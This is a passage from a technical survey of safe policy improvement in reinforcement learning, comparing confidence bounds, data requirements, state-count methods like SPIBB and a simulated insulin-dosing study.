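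Part of the log goes to fitting a model of the environment and finding each teammate's most likely type. The model supplies the predictions for a doubly robust estimate, which the algorithm computes on the rest of the log. Zorzi and colleagues compared this with per-decision importance sampling in three games, using four candidates in each:

- In Chain World, where three agents advance only by choosing the same action, the doubly robust version never returned an unsafe policy. Simply picking the candidate with the highest estimated return did so in 10% to 25% of runs. With the t-test, the algorithm returned a policy in about a quarter of runs from only 20 episodes.
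- In two-player blackjack, the algorithm needed about 5,000 episodes before it began to return policies regularly. The t-test version occasionally returned an unsafe policy from a very small log. Per-decision importance sampling returned nothing even with 10,000 episodes.
- In level-based foraging, where agents collect food together, the t-test version returned a safe policy in about 75% of runs with 10,000 episodes. The empirical Bernstein version did slightly worse.

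The foraging test had about 30 runs per log size, so zero errors is consistent with a true error rate of nearly 10%, almost twice the permitted δ of 0.05.

The exact version also has a gap in its proof. The capped Bernstein bound requires nonnegative estimates, but doubly robust estimates can be negative. Zorzi and colleagues therefore add a constant, L(R_max + 2V_max), where L is the number of steps and R_max and V_max are the largest reward and value. This constant doesn't account for the importance weights, so it can be too small. For one step with a weight of 100, a reward of 0 and a predicted value of 1, the estimate is 100 × (0 − 1) + 1 = −99, and adding the constant, which is 3, still leaves it negative. In the two larger games, Zorzi and colleagues also restricted the estimates to a known range, which removes extreme negative values but can make the average too high.

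### Using the same data for selection and testing

Cho and colleagues designed SNPL (safe noisy policy learning) for single-decision problems with thousands of candidate policies. SNPL uses the whole log for both selection and testing, which is possible if the selection depends very little on any single observation. This property is called stability. A selection method is ε-stable if replacing one of the n observations changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The definition comes from differential privacy, which protects individual records in published statistics.

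A stable selection can only slightly favor policies that look good by luck, and a stricter test level compensates for this:

δ′ = (δ − β) exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/β)/2)).

The user chooses β between 0 and δ to maximize δ′. For δ = 0.1, the corrected level is 0.081 when ε = 0.1/√n and 0.035 when ε = 0.5/√n.

SNPL goes through each candidate policy in turn and computes a lower bound for each constraint. It adds random noise to the smallest of these bounds and keeps the policy if the result exceeds a noisy threshold centered on zero. Once it has kept a set number of policies, it tests them without noise at level δ′ and returns the best one that passes, or the baseline if none does. The union bound has to cover only the kept policies.

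Cho and colleagues tested SNPL on data from a technology company that wanted to choose which users to send SMS messages. The company had run a randomized trial with about 1.2 million observations. Most of these went into constructing 2,949 candidate policies, which left about 13,000 for selection and testing. A new policy had to improve user retention without raising costs by more than 50%, at δ = 0.1. The researchers drew logs of different sizes from the 13,000 observations, 300 of each size.

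With finite-sample bounds and 12,000 observations, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. Data splitting and a union bound over all the candidates each did so in at most 34% of runs, and SNPL's average gain in retention was 150% higher than the best alternative's. With approximate bounds SNPL's advantage was smaller, and at 4,000 observations the full union bound produced a larger average gain than SNPL. None of the policies that SNPL returned was unsafe.

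The results reversed in synthetic tests where the policies differed more clearly. With 2,500 candidates, SNPL returned a new policy in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the full union bound and 51% for a split that used a quarter of the data for selection.

The size of the noise may explain both results. SNPL's recommended settings keep at most ten policies. Under these settings and SNPL's formulas, the noise added to each bound in the SMS test has a scale of at least 29, while the outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the scale to 0.1 would take about a billion observations. The ten surviving policies are so close to a random draw from the first few dozen on the list that the selection is barely informed by the data. This does not weaken the guarantee, because a random choice is very stable. But the SMS gains probably came from testing only ten policies, in a class that earlier data had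 already narrowed to good ones, rather than from informed selection.

### Improving a policy repeatedly

After deploying a better policy, a user can collect data with it and try to improve again. The 2015 paper automates this with an algorithm called Daedalus, which keeps a list of policies that have passed the test, starting with the initial policy. In each round, Daedalus runs the policy on the list with the highest estimated return, splits the new trajectories between the training and test sets, and then selects and tests a candidate. If the candidate passes and looks better than every policy on the list, Daedalus adds it and empties the test set.

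Each round has an error rate of at most δ, so the union bound limits the probability of adding at least one unsafe policy in k rounds to min{1, kδ}. The paper prints this limit as min{1, 2δ}. At δ = 0.05, the union bound is 50% after ten rounds and 100% after 20. A user who plans k rounds can keep the overall limit at δ by running each test at δ/k.

Emptying the test set wastes data, so Thomas and colleagues also propose Daedalus2, which keeps the old test data. After the first policy change, that data has determined which policy generates the new trajectories, and those trajectories influence the next candidate. Daedalus2 then tests the candidate partly on the same old data, so the importance-weighted returns may be biased. Even with an exact bound, its guarantee is strict only up to the first policy change.

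Thomas and colleagues expect the bias to be small compared with the benefit of a growing test set, and they recommend Daedalus2. The low error rates in their repeated-improvement experiments, which used Daedalus2, support the method but do not prove its guarantee.

Both versions keep ρ at the estimated return of the initial policy, so a later policy can pass even if it is worse than the one it replaces. Comparing each policy only with its predecessor can be worse if the test tolerates small losses, because they can add up. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem in language-model systems that repeatedly revise their own prompts. If each revision may lower the score on one type of task by 0.05, ten revisions can lower it by 0.5. Comparing every revision with the starting version limits the total loss to 0.05 plus estimation error.

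Hamm and Zhang also calculate how large a test set must be to be reused when the revision process receives only the pass or fail result for each version. For 50 rounds with at most five accepted revisions and δ = 0.05, their bound requires a test set about 3.4 times as large as one fresh set, but it replaces 50 fresh sets. Daedalus2 does not meet their condition because it also uses the test trajectories to decide which policy to run next.

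### Testing as the data arrive

A user may want to check the bound after every trajectory and stop as soon as the policy passes. Bongers, a researcher at the Dutch institute CWI, explains that this invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, because the sample size then depends on the results. If a user applies a two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. With unlimited checks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

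Anytime-valid methods replace the single bound with a confidence sequence, a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … for which

Pr(μ ≥ Lₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ.

The user can then stop at any time, for any reason. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) applies Hoeffding's inequality after each observation n at level δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²). These levels add up to δ, so the union bound covers every check. For values between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the one-sided margin after 1,000 observations is 0.093, compared with 0.039 for a single planned test. Checking only after every 100 observations reduces the margin to 0.064, because the 1,000th observation is then only the tenth check.

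The betting method described earlier does not need to divide δ in this way. By Ville's inequality, the 5% limit on the chance of ending with $20 also applies to the chance of ever reaching $20, so the test can stop as soon as the capital reaches that amount. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) develops confidence sequences for logged single-decision problems that allow the behavior policy to change over time and do not require a known limit on the importance weights.

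*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) extends this work to m policies by giving each a confidence sequence at level δ/m. The procedure drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. Molitor applied it to an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria that compared seven ways of discouraging people from sharing misinformation with doing nothing. The procedure eliminated two of the seven after about 1,000 users. It eliminated the option of doing nothing after about 13,000, when the data showed that at least one intervention was an improvement. Three interventions remained at the end.

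Early stopping saves the most data when the best policy is further ahead than the user expected. In Molitor's simulations, it saved about 20% of the sample when the gap was 25% larger than planned, and 60% to 80% when the gap was two to three times as large as planned. The method assumes that each policy's expected return stays constant over time and that the behavior policy sometimes takes each action the candidate policies might take.

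For sequences of decisions, Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, derives the smallest number of episodes that any valid test needs to show that a new policy beats the behavior policy. On average, the test must see at least

ln(1/δ) / K*

episodes. K* measures how different the logged data are from the most similar data that could arise if the new policy were no better. If K* is 0.021, a test at δ = 0.05 needs at least 143 episodes on average. K* is zero if the new policy would not beat the old one when every action missing from the log earned the worst possible reward, and no amount of data is then enough. Of 40 random problems with missing actions, 26 were impossible to certify in this sense, although the new policy was truly better in 18 of them.

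Wang also builds a betting test that approaches this limit as δ becomes small. The test bets that the new policy is better and hedges with fair bets on the logged actions, whose probabilities are known. On tasks that require memory, its median stopping time was 1.13 to 1.43 times the theoretical minimum. Tests based on the 2015 truncated bound, the empirical Bernstein inequality and a newer smoothing method needed 9 to 52 times as many episodes, or failed to reach a decision. The basic version must enumerate every possible episode, so Wang offers a more conservative one for larger problems. In both versions, the user must fix the new policy before the test begins.

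Bongers and two coauthors are developing approximate confidence sequences for general reinforcement learning, which require weaker assumptions but are valid only for large samples. In a gridworld simulation, their sequence kept the probability of ever missing the true value below the chosen level, while an ordinary approximate interval did not.

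## How much data each bound needs

A policy passes the safety test when the lower bound on its expected return is at least ρ, the smallest expected return that the user will accept. Let μ be the policy's true expected return, and let Δ = μ − ρ. If the sample mean equals μ, the policy passes once the margin that the bound subtracts from the sample mean is no larger than Δ. Setting each bound's margin equal to Δ and solving for n gives the number of trajectories that bound needs.

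### Solving for the sample size

For Hoeffding's inequality, the result is

n = b² ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²).

For the t-test, it is approximately

n = (zσ/Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the importance-weighted returns and z is the critical value of the normal distribution, 1.645 at δ = 0.05.

The empirical Bernstein margin has one term that shrinks with √n and another that shrinks with n. Treating n − 1 as n turns the condition into a quadratic equation in √n:

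Δn − A√n − B = 0, with A = σ√(2 ln(2/δ)) and B = 7b ln(2/δ)/3.

Its positive solution is

√n = [A + √(A² + 4BΔ)] / (2Δ).

Suppose b = 10, σ = 0.5, Δ = 0.05 and δ = 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality needs 100 × 3.00 / 0.005, or about 59,900 trajectories. For the empirical Bernstein bound, A is 1.36 and B is 86.1, so √n is 57.2 and n is about 3,280 trajectories. The t-test needs 16.45², or about 271 trajectories, and 272 with the slightly larger multiplier from Student's distribution.

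The next table changes one quantity at a time:

| Change | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59,900 | 3,280 | 272 |
| b = 20 | 239,700 | 5,450 | 272 |
| σ = 1 | 59,900 | 5,890 | 1,084 |
| Δ = 0.025 | 239,700 | 8,430 | 1,084 |
| δ = 0.01 | 92,100 | 4,710 | 544 |
| δ = 0.001 | 138,200 | 6,750 | 960 |

In the starting case, the range term makes up just over half of the empirical Bernstein bound's margin. That term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so halving Δ multiplies the data needed by only 2.6, compared with 4 for the other two bounds.

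Increasing confidence takes less additional data than increasing precision. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% makes the error limit 50 times stricter but multiplies the data requirement by only 2.1 to 3.5.

### The chance of passing

With these sample sizes, a policy that deserves to pass will do so only about half the time, because the sample mean falls below μ on about half of all logs. For a 90% chance of passing, Δ has to cover the margin plus another 1.28 standard errors. The t-test then needs

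n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × σ/Δ)²,

or about 860 trajectories, more than three times as many as before. The empirical Bernstein bound needs about 4,360, and Hoeffding's inequality about 66,400, an increase of only 11%. Hoeffding's margin was already 24 standard errors wide, so a little more makes hardly any difference.

*A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems* (Bastani, Bastani and Chen, 2026) defines sample complexity to limit both kinds of error. An algorithm may give a wrong answer with probability at most δ and may abstain with probability at most δ. At δ = 0.05, this standard raises the t-test's requirement to about 1,080.

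The amount of data needed also depends on the goal. Finding the best policy takes more data than finding an improvement, because the best policy must make the right choice even for people whom the choice barely affects, while an improved policy can keep the current choice for them. Showing that an improvement exists, without identifying it, never takes more data than finding one. Bastani and colleagues prove that it takes less data than finding one with any algorithm that meets a natural monotonicity condition. After an algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF), testing whether an improvement exists could help a user decide whether to collect more data.

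### Longer episodes

Both b and σ grow with the length of an episode. Take the earlier example in which the behavior policy picks between two actions at random and the evaluation policy picks them with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. If every return is close to 1, then after T steps b is 1.4ᵀ and σ² is 1.16ᵀ − 1. With Δ and δ both at 0.05, the requirements are:

| Steps | Hoeffding | Empirical Bernstein | t-test |
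|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17,300 | 4,920 | 1,190 |
| 10 | 501,000 | 18,700 | 3,690 |
| 20 | 419 million | 264,000 | 20,000 |

Each extra step in an episode multiplies the data Hoeffding's bound needs by 1.96. In long episodes, the factor is close to 1.4 for the empirical Bernstein bound and 1.16 for the t-test.

Capping the returns reduces the data needed in the 20-step case. A cap of about 154 lowers the mean by only 0.005 but cuts the range from 837 to 154. The truncated bound then needs about 107,000 trajectories, or 112,000 including the 5% of the log that the user sets aside to choose the cap.

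The t-test's figure of 20,000 trajectories relies on a normal approximation that is still poor at that sample size. The weights have a skewness of about 31, so by the earlier rule it takes about 480,000 trajectories for the error rate to come within half a percentage point of 5%. With fewer trajectories, the long upper tail of the weights makes the lower bound lower than a 5% error rate requires.

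### The advertising evaluation

In their 2015 paper on off-policy evaluation, Thomas and colleagues applied these bounds to a realistic problem. They used data from a Fortune 50 company's website to train a simulator of its visitors. In each trajectory, a policy chose between two classes of advertisement 20 times, based on 31 numbers describing the visitor. The reward was 1 for a click and 0 otherwise.

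An in-house learning algorithm at Adobe produced a new policy. Over a million simulated trajectories for each policy, the expected return was about 0.0765 clicks for the old policy and 0.086 for the new one. This was a 12% improvement, but the gap Δ was only 0.0095 clicks.

With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the truncated bound showed with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. The lower bound was 0.077, an improvement of less than 1%, which Thomas and colleagues thought might not justify the cost of deployment. With another 3 million trajectories, the bound rose to 0.0803, an improvement of 5%. They then ran the new policy for a million trajectories and recomputed the bound from all 6 million. The paper gives the result as 0.81, presumably a misprint for 0.081.

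Two million was close to the minimum. The bound of 0.077 was only 0.0005 above the old policy's value, and over ten repetitions of the experiment, the bound's standard deviation was as high as 0.002 at some log sizes. Another log of the same length could easily have given a bound below the old policy's value. The site had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so collecting a longer log was feasible.

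The reported bounds also give a rough idea of how much more data importance weighting requires. The margins were about 0.009 with 2 million trajectories and 0.0057 with 5 million. Their ratio matches √(5/2), so nearly all of the margin came from the variance term. The standard deviation of the weighted returns must then have been about 4.6, compared with only about 0.3 for the number of clicks in a trajectory if clicks are roughly independent. To detect the improvement, a t-test would need about 2,600 trajectories if the new policy were observed directly, but about 600,000 with the weighted returns.

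Hoeffding's inequality never gave a lower bound above −22, even with 20 million trajectories. This implies that b was at least 80,000 clicks, so certifying the improvement would take about 100 trillion trajectories.

Thomas's dissertation reports a much smaller data requirement in another version of the advertising test. Thomas applied the truncated bound to rescaled per-decision estimates from 100,000 trajectories. The 95% lower bound on the new policy's click rate was 0.447% per advertisement, above the old policy's rate of 0.432%. The new policy's true rate was about 0.496%.

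### The policy-improvement experiments

The evaluation above used a new policy fixed in advance, but the algorithm in the 2015 paper on policy improvement also had to find one. Thomas and colleagues tested this algorithm on a 4 × 4 gridworld with episodes of at most ten steps, on mountain car, and on an advertising simulator built with data from a different company. In all three, they set δ to 0.05 and ρ to an estimate of the initial policy's return.

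On mountain car, the exact truncated bound first produced an improvement with 900 trajectories, or 400 with cross-validation. BCa did so with as few as 50, 40 of which were in the test set. The t-test needed more data than BCa but less than the exact bound. With 5,000 trajectories, all three versions found an optimal policy.

Collecting the data in stages helped further. With 200 trajectories in a single batch, the t-test and BCa versions reached an average return of about 0.6. Daedalus2, which updates the policy after every 50 trajectories in this task, reached between 0.7 and 0.86 with the same number of trajectories. Each better policy generates data closer to what the next candidate would produce, which reduces the spread of the weights.

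For comparison, Thomas and colleagues considered conservative policy iteration, an older algorithm whose theory also guarantees steady improvement. On the gridworld, it would have needed more than the 1,400 trajectories shown in their plots to change the policy even once.

The error rate was below 0.6% in all three tasks, against a permitted 5%. However, BCa's error rate was slightly above 5% when Thomas repeated the gamma experiment with a million trials and samples as small as five values.

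### Why hundreds were enough

The two papers used almost identical advertising tasks, with data from different companies. In the policy-improvement runs, which covered only about 3,000 episodes, the exact bound produced its first improvement before the runs ended, while the evaluation needed 2 million episodes. Episode length cannot explain this difference, although it helps explain the one on the gridworld, where episodes were half as long.

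The ratio σ/Δ is a more likely explanation. Its square determines how much data the t-test needs and accounts for much of what the truncated bound needs. In the advertising evaluation, σ/Δ was about 480. A candidate with σ = 1 and Δ = 0.3 has a ratio of 3.3, so the t-test needs only about 32 trajectories.

The policy-improvement algorithm searches for policies that it predicts will pass the safety test, and these tend to have large gains and stable weights. In the evaluation, by contrast, the bound was applied to whatever policy the in-house algorithm proposed, and that policy's gain was small compared with the noise in its weighted returns.

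Estimating σ and Δ for the policy in question from a small pilot log is therefore a better guide to how much data a bound needs than assuming that 50, 900 or 2 million is typical. But if the pilot contains none of the rare large weights, its estimate of σ will be too low.

### Counting visits to states

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) introduced the method of the same name (SPIBB) for environments with a finite number of states and actions. SPIBB does not use importance weights. It assumes a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

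SPIBB counts how often each state-action pair appears in the log. If a pair appears too few times, the new policy copies the behavior policy's probability for that action. In each state, the remaining probability goes to the well-observed action with the highest value in a model estimated from the log. SPIBB can therefore change a policy in states the log covers well and leave it unchanged elsewhere, whereas an importance-sampling test accepts or rejects the whole candidate policy.

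The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the behavior policy's. The user chooses ζ, the permitted loss. The original analysis requires

N = [32 V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²)] × ln(2|S||A|2^|S| / δ)

visits to each pair that the algorithm may change. Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and V is the largest possible absolute value of the expected return. An earlier method needed a quarter as many visits per pair, but it needed them for every pair in the environment.

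Because 2^|S| is inside the logarithm, N grows almost linearly with the number of states. The 2^|S| term is there because an action might lead to any state. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes this term by breaking each random transition into a chain of two-way choices. For example, an action with three possible outcomes becomes a choice between the first outcome and the other two, followed by a choice between those two. This changes the logarithm to ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ). The chain is used only in the proof, so the algorithm stays the same.

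With 100 states, four actions, V = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ = ζ = 0.1, the original formula requires about 100 million visits per state-action pair and the new one about 21 million. With 1,000 states, the figures are 902 million and 27 million. A further refinement lowers the 21 million to about 16 million, but it assumes that all values of an unknown transition probability are equally likely before any data are seen. Its 90% confidence therefore depends partly on that assumption, whereas δ in an exact bound limits the error rate in any environment.

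Wienhöft and colleagues call such numbers infeasible in practice. Researchers usually choose a threshold by hand and calculate the permitted loss, ζ, from it. For the 100-state example, a threshold of 200 visits gives a ζ of about 32, minus any improvement the model predicts. But all expected returns lie between −1 and 1, so no policy could lose more than 2, and the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible loss.

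Recent experiments have the same problem. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) used thresholds of 200 and 1,000 visits. In a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, the permitted losses in return were about 41 and 19, respectively. If a win is worth 1 point and a defeat −1, a loss of 41 exceeds the 40-point gap between winning every round and losing every round.

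The paper's main contribution is a way to use known structure to learn more from the same log. For example, the chance of slipping on a slippery grid may be the same in every square, so the algorithm can pool observations from all of them. It can also remove actions that no optimal policy would take. In some environments, each technique reduced the data required by a factor of about 100. With pooling, however, one wrong estimate affects many states. In three of the environments, the worst runs performed worse than the behavior policy, and the drops were larger with pooling than with standard SPIBB. A higher threshold reduced these losses.

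*Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Simão, 2023) reports similar savings, of orders of magnitude, when each variable in the environment depends on only a few others. The dissertation also extends the guarantee to cases where the behavior policy is unknown and the user has to estimate it from the log.

A softer version of SPIBB lets the new policy deviate slightly from the behavior policy even for rarely seen pairs. Scholl (2021), in *Evaluation of Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, found that the published safety proof for these algorithms does not apply to them, and proved a corrected theorem for a more restricted version. The original algorithms still performed safely in Scholl's experiments, as did a heuristic variant.

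In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) describe the visit counts needed for a tight guarantee as still "prohibitively large", and their experiments use thresholds of three or seven visits. To compensate, they add a shield, which blocks an action if it might lead, with more than a chosen probability, to a state the user has marked as unsafe. The shield uses Hoeffding's inequality to put a range around each transition probability and then assumes the worst case within those ranges.

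With small logs, the shielded algorithms did better both on average and in the worst 1% of runs. In a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states, the worst shielded runs beat the unshielded average. But the shield's formal guarantee also needs data. In a model with 1,000 possible transitions, estimating each probability to within 0.1 at 90% overall confidence takes about 500 visits per state-action pair. After seven visits, the margin of error is 0.84, which rules out very little. If no action in a state meets the safety limit, Galesloot and colleagues allow the actions that come closest to meeting it, and the guarantee does not cover that state.

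SPIBB's data requirement grows more slowly with the horizon than importance sampling's. If V stays fixed, N grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. For the 100-state environment, SPIBB needs about 21 million visits per pair at a horizon of 20 and 2.1 billion at 200. In the example with action probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, importance sampling with a t-test and Δ = 0.1 needs about 5,000 trajectories for 20 steps but about 2 quadrillion for 200. Importance sampling therefore needs much less data for short episodes, but neither approach gives a practical guarantee for very long ones without additional structure.

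### The bounds side by side

Except in the last row, the sample sizes below are for the worked example with b = 10, σ = 0.5 and Δ = δ = 0.05, and they give about an even chance of passing.

| Bound | Main assumptions | Strictness | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Independent values with a known maximum b | Exact | 59,900 trajectories; grows with b² |
| Empirical Bernstein | Independent values with one known maximum for all | Exact | 3,280; grows with b when the range term dominates |
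| Anderson, one-sided | Independent, identically distributed, nonnegative values | Exact | At most 59,900; does not depend on b |
| Truncated | Independent, nonnegative values; cap chosen on separate data | Exact | About 3,450 with the cap at b; often fewer with a lower cap |
| t-test | Normally distributed sample mean | Approximate | 272, or 860 for a 90% chance of passing |
| BCa bootstrap | Resampled logs vary as real logs would | Approximate | Similar to the t-test; fewer with a long upper tail |
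| SPIBB | Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions | Exact, with a permitted loss ζ | 21 million visits per state-action pair for 100 states, four actions and ζ = δ = 0.1 |

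## The insulin-dosing study

A safety test needs much less data when each episode involves a single random choice and the new policies stay within the range of the old one. The 2019 study by Thomas and colleagues met both conditions and improved insulin dosing for a simulated patient using a few months of records. Unlike the advertising experiments, where the only harm was a lower return, the study also separated the safety constraint from the objective. The algorithm tries to keep blood sugar near a target, and the constraint concerns only low blood sugar.

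### Objective and constraint

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, the hormone that moves sugar out of the blood. Many inject a dose before each meal, and a bolus calculator works out the amount:

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR.

Blood glucose is in milligrams per deciliter (mg/dL), and the target in the study was 108. CR is the number of grams of carbohydrate that one unit of insulin covers. CF is the number of mg/dL by which one unit should lower blood glucose. If glucose is 132, a meal has 60 grams of carbohydrate, CR = 10 and CF = 12, the dose is 8 units: 2 to correct glucose and 6 to cover the meal. Lowering CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 9.1 units.

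A specialist usually makes an educated guess at CR and CF, then adjusts them at follow-up visits every three to six months. The study's algorithm makes this adjustment from the patient's records. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, which does long-term damage, and too much causes hypoglycemia, which can lead to confusion, coma or death.

The objective, which Thomas and colleagues adopted from a 2014 master's thesis, scores each minute of the day by the glucose level x:

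−(x − 108)² / 1623 if x is below 108,

−(x − 108)² / 3246 if x is 108 or above.

The return is the average score over the day. The constraint uses a second return, computed the same way except that everything above 108 scores 0. A new policy is unsafe if its expected second return is lower than the old policy's, and δ is 0.05.

The objective penalizes an error below the target twice as heavily as an equal error above it, but it still permits trades that a physician might reject. A minute at 70 mg/dL, the usual threshold for hypoglycemia, scores −0.89, while a minute at 180, the threshold for high blood sugar, scores −1.60. Accepting one more minute at 70 to avoid one at 180 therefore improves the total score. The second return has no penalty for the minute at 180, so avoiding it cannot make up for the extra minute at 70.

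### The patient and the candidates

The patient was adult#003 in the Type 1 Diabetes Metabolic Simulator (T1DMS), which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials. Each simulated day had three meals of random sizes at random times, so the same settings gave different results on different days.

Thomas and colleagues assumed that a physician had proposed ranges of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF. Each day, the calculator drew one pair of values at random from these ranges and used it for all of that day's meals. For this patient, a CR near 8.5 causes frequent hypoglycemia. The best CR values are around 10, and CF matters little once CR is right.

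The algorithm could replace the physician's ranges with one of 27 narrower candidates. On a plot of CR against CF, the original ranges form a rectangle, and each candidate is a smaller rectangle inside it with a quarter of the area. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. It computes an upper confidence bound on the second return under the original ranges, using every day in the log.
2. It computes a lower confidence bound on the second return for each candidate.
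3. It keeps the candidates whose lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound from step 1.
4. It returns the kept candidate with the highest estimated value of the objective, or NSF if none remains, in which case the physician's ranges stay in place.

All 28 bounds come from the t-test at level 0.05/28, so that they hold together with approximately 95% confidence.

### Why a few months of data were enough

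Importance sampling usually multiplies one ratio per decision. Here the only random choice that the policy makes is the morning draw of CR and CF. Once they are fixed, the formula determines every dose, so the weight is a single ratio:

w = (candidate's density at the day's CR and CF) / (original density at the same point).

Both densities are uniform, so w is 4 if the day's pair lies inside the candidate's rectangle and 0 if it lies outside. If the calculator had drawn a new pair before each of the three meals, a day would have nonzero weight only if all three pairs fell inside. That would happen on one day in 64, or about three days in a log of 180.

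Ordinary importance sampling still adds avoidable noise. It multiplies the returns of the usable days by 4 and divides the total by the number of days in the log. If 13 of 40 days are usable instead of the expected 10, the estimate is 1.3 times the usable days' average. Having too few usable days is more dangerous. The second return is never above zero, and zero means no low blood sugar, so a shortage moves the estimate toward zero and makes a candidate look safer than it is.

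*Importance Sampling with Unequal Support* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) removes this noise by using the known probability, c, that a logged day is usable. The method multiplies each weight by c, then divides the total of the weighted returns by the number of usable days. With c = 1/4, every usable day has a weight of 1, and the estimate is the average return on those days. Weighted importance sampling gives the same result in this case. It is usually biased, but here the usable days are a random sample of days under the candidate, so the estimate is unbiased whenever the log contains at least one usable day.

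The correction also works with exact bounds, and for c = 1/4 it roughly halves the margin of Hoeffding's inequality. Thomas and Brunskill tested the method on adult#003 with 30 days of data and a series of increasingly narrow candidates. The variance of ordinary importance sampling approached 0.06, a standard deviation of about 0.24, while the best and worst settings in the physician's range differ in expected return by only about 0.06.

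After 180 days, each candidate has about 45 usable days, and the t-test's margin is 0.46 standard deviations of the daily score. The upper bound for the original ranges adds 0.22 if their scores have the same spread, so a candidate's average must exceed the log's by about 0.7 standard deviations to pass. After 30 days, with eight usable days, the required difference is about 2.1 standard deviations. Few candidates could achieve that unless their scores varied much less from day to day.

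Thomas and colleagues reduced the variation with a control variate based on a model, a second simulated patient who responds similarly to adult#003. The best settings for the model would have given adult#003 frequent hypoglycemia, so the model was unfit for choosing a policy, but it could still reduce the variation. Results without the control variate were similar, though not quite as strong. A model of a real patient would probably be less accurate, since this one came from the same simulator as adult#003.

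### Results over 200 trials

Thomas and colleagues ran the algorithm 200 times at each log length, from 5 days to a year. They compared it with an unconstrained version that always returned the candidate with the highest estimated objective. To check the results, they simulated 500 days under each returned candidate.

The Seldonian version returned a new range in some trials after one month and frequently from about 75 days. It always returned one after what the supplement calls 5 months, or roughly 180 days, which is about the longest usual gap between follow-up visits. In the 2017 version of the experiment, it took 100 to 150 days to return solutions frequently.

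The Seldonian version never increased low blood sugar. With zero failures in 200 trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1.5% for any one log length, well below δ. The unconstrained version often increased low blood sugar when it had little data, and some of its choices also lowered the objective.

From about 75 days, the unconstrained version was safe in at least 95% of trials, so its earlier failures came mostly from noisy estimates rather than a conflict between the objective and the constraint. Thomas and colleagues conclude that the guarantee had little downside, since the Seldonian version began to return solutions frequently at about the same time. The guarantee helped most before then, when the Seldonian version usually returned NSF. However, the comparison required a simulator, and a physician with one patient's log could not tell when the unconstrained version had become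 safe.

Before any change, adult#003 spent 1.02% of the day, about 15 minutes, at or below 70 mg/dL. Every range the Seldonian version returned shortened that time. Time above 180 mg/dL increased, which the constraint allowed.

### Other constraints and patients

Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other constraints, using 32 trials for each log length:

- Time at or below 70 mg/dL must not increase. The algorithm needed more data than before, probably because most readings are above 70 and contribute nothing to this measure. The original constraint return registers every reading below 108.
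- Time at or above 180 mg/dL must not increase. This constraint does conflict with the objective, since every candidate that improved the objective also increased the time spent high. The unconstrained version kept violating it even with a year of data, while the Seldonian version returned NSF in every trial.
- The objective itself must not decrease. The unconstrained version sometimes violated this constraint, and the Seldonian version satisfied it with at least the required probability.

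The second case shows most clearly why a separate constraint is useful, because more data could not have fixed the unconstrained algorithm. It also shows a limitation of the published algorithm, which chooses the best candidate that passes the safety test but never checks whether that candidate improves on the old policy's return. With enough data, a candidate that reduced high blood sugar but worsened the objective could have passed. Users can protect both by adding the objective as another constraint.

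When the starting ranges are 20 to 30 for CR and 5 to 10 for CF, the calculator gives too little insulin for meals and too much to correct high readings, so blood sugar goes both too high and too low. Starting from these ranges, the algorithm found new ones that reduced both problems.

Thomas and colleagues also tested all four constraints on the simulator's ten adults. They kept adult#003's original ranges, which were a poor choice for some of the others. In every case the rate of unsafe results was well below 5%, while the unconstrained version frequently returned unsafe ranges. With only 32 trials, even zero failures is consistent with a true rate of up to 8.9%, so these tests alone cannot confirm the 5% limit.

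The guarantee applies to each patient separately, whereas a typical trial of a dosing method shows an average benefit across a group. Even so, up to about 5% of a clinic's patients could end up with more low blood sugar than before.

### Limits of the experiment

Thomas and colleagues present the study as a proof of principle and do not propose the algorithm for clinical use. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not ready to test it on people. The guarantee is also only quasi-Seldonian, because it relies on a t-test. The equal weights remove the extreme values that importance sampling often produces, but a short log could still contain no rare, severe episodes of low blood sugar, and the t-test is least reliable in that case.

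The dosing formula does not account for exercise or for insulin still active from earlier injections. The simulator is also simplified. *Towards the Integration of an Islet-Based Biosensor in Closed-Loop Therapies* notes that version 3.2, which the study used, assumes that insulin sensitivity stays constant over the day. According to *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2017 version added this variation. Real patients may also not follow the calculator's recommendations. A 2026 review, *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, describes a randomized trial of a different adaptive calculator, ABC4D. The calculator was safe but did not improve blood sugar control, and participants accepted 79% of its recommended meal doses, compared with 94% for a standard calculator.

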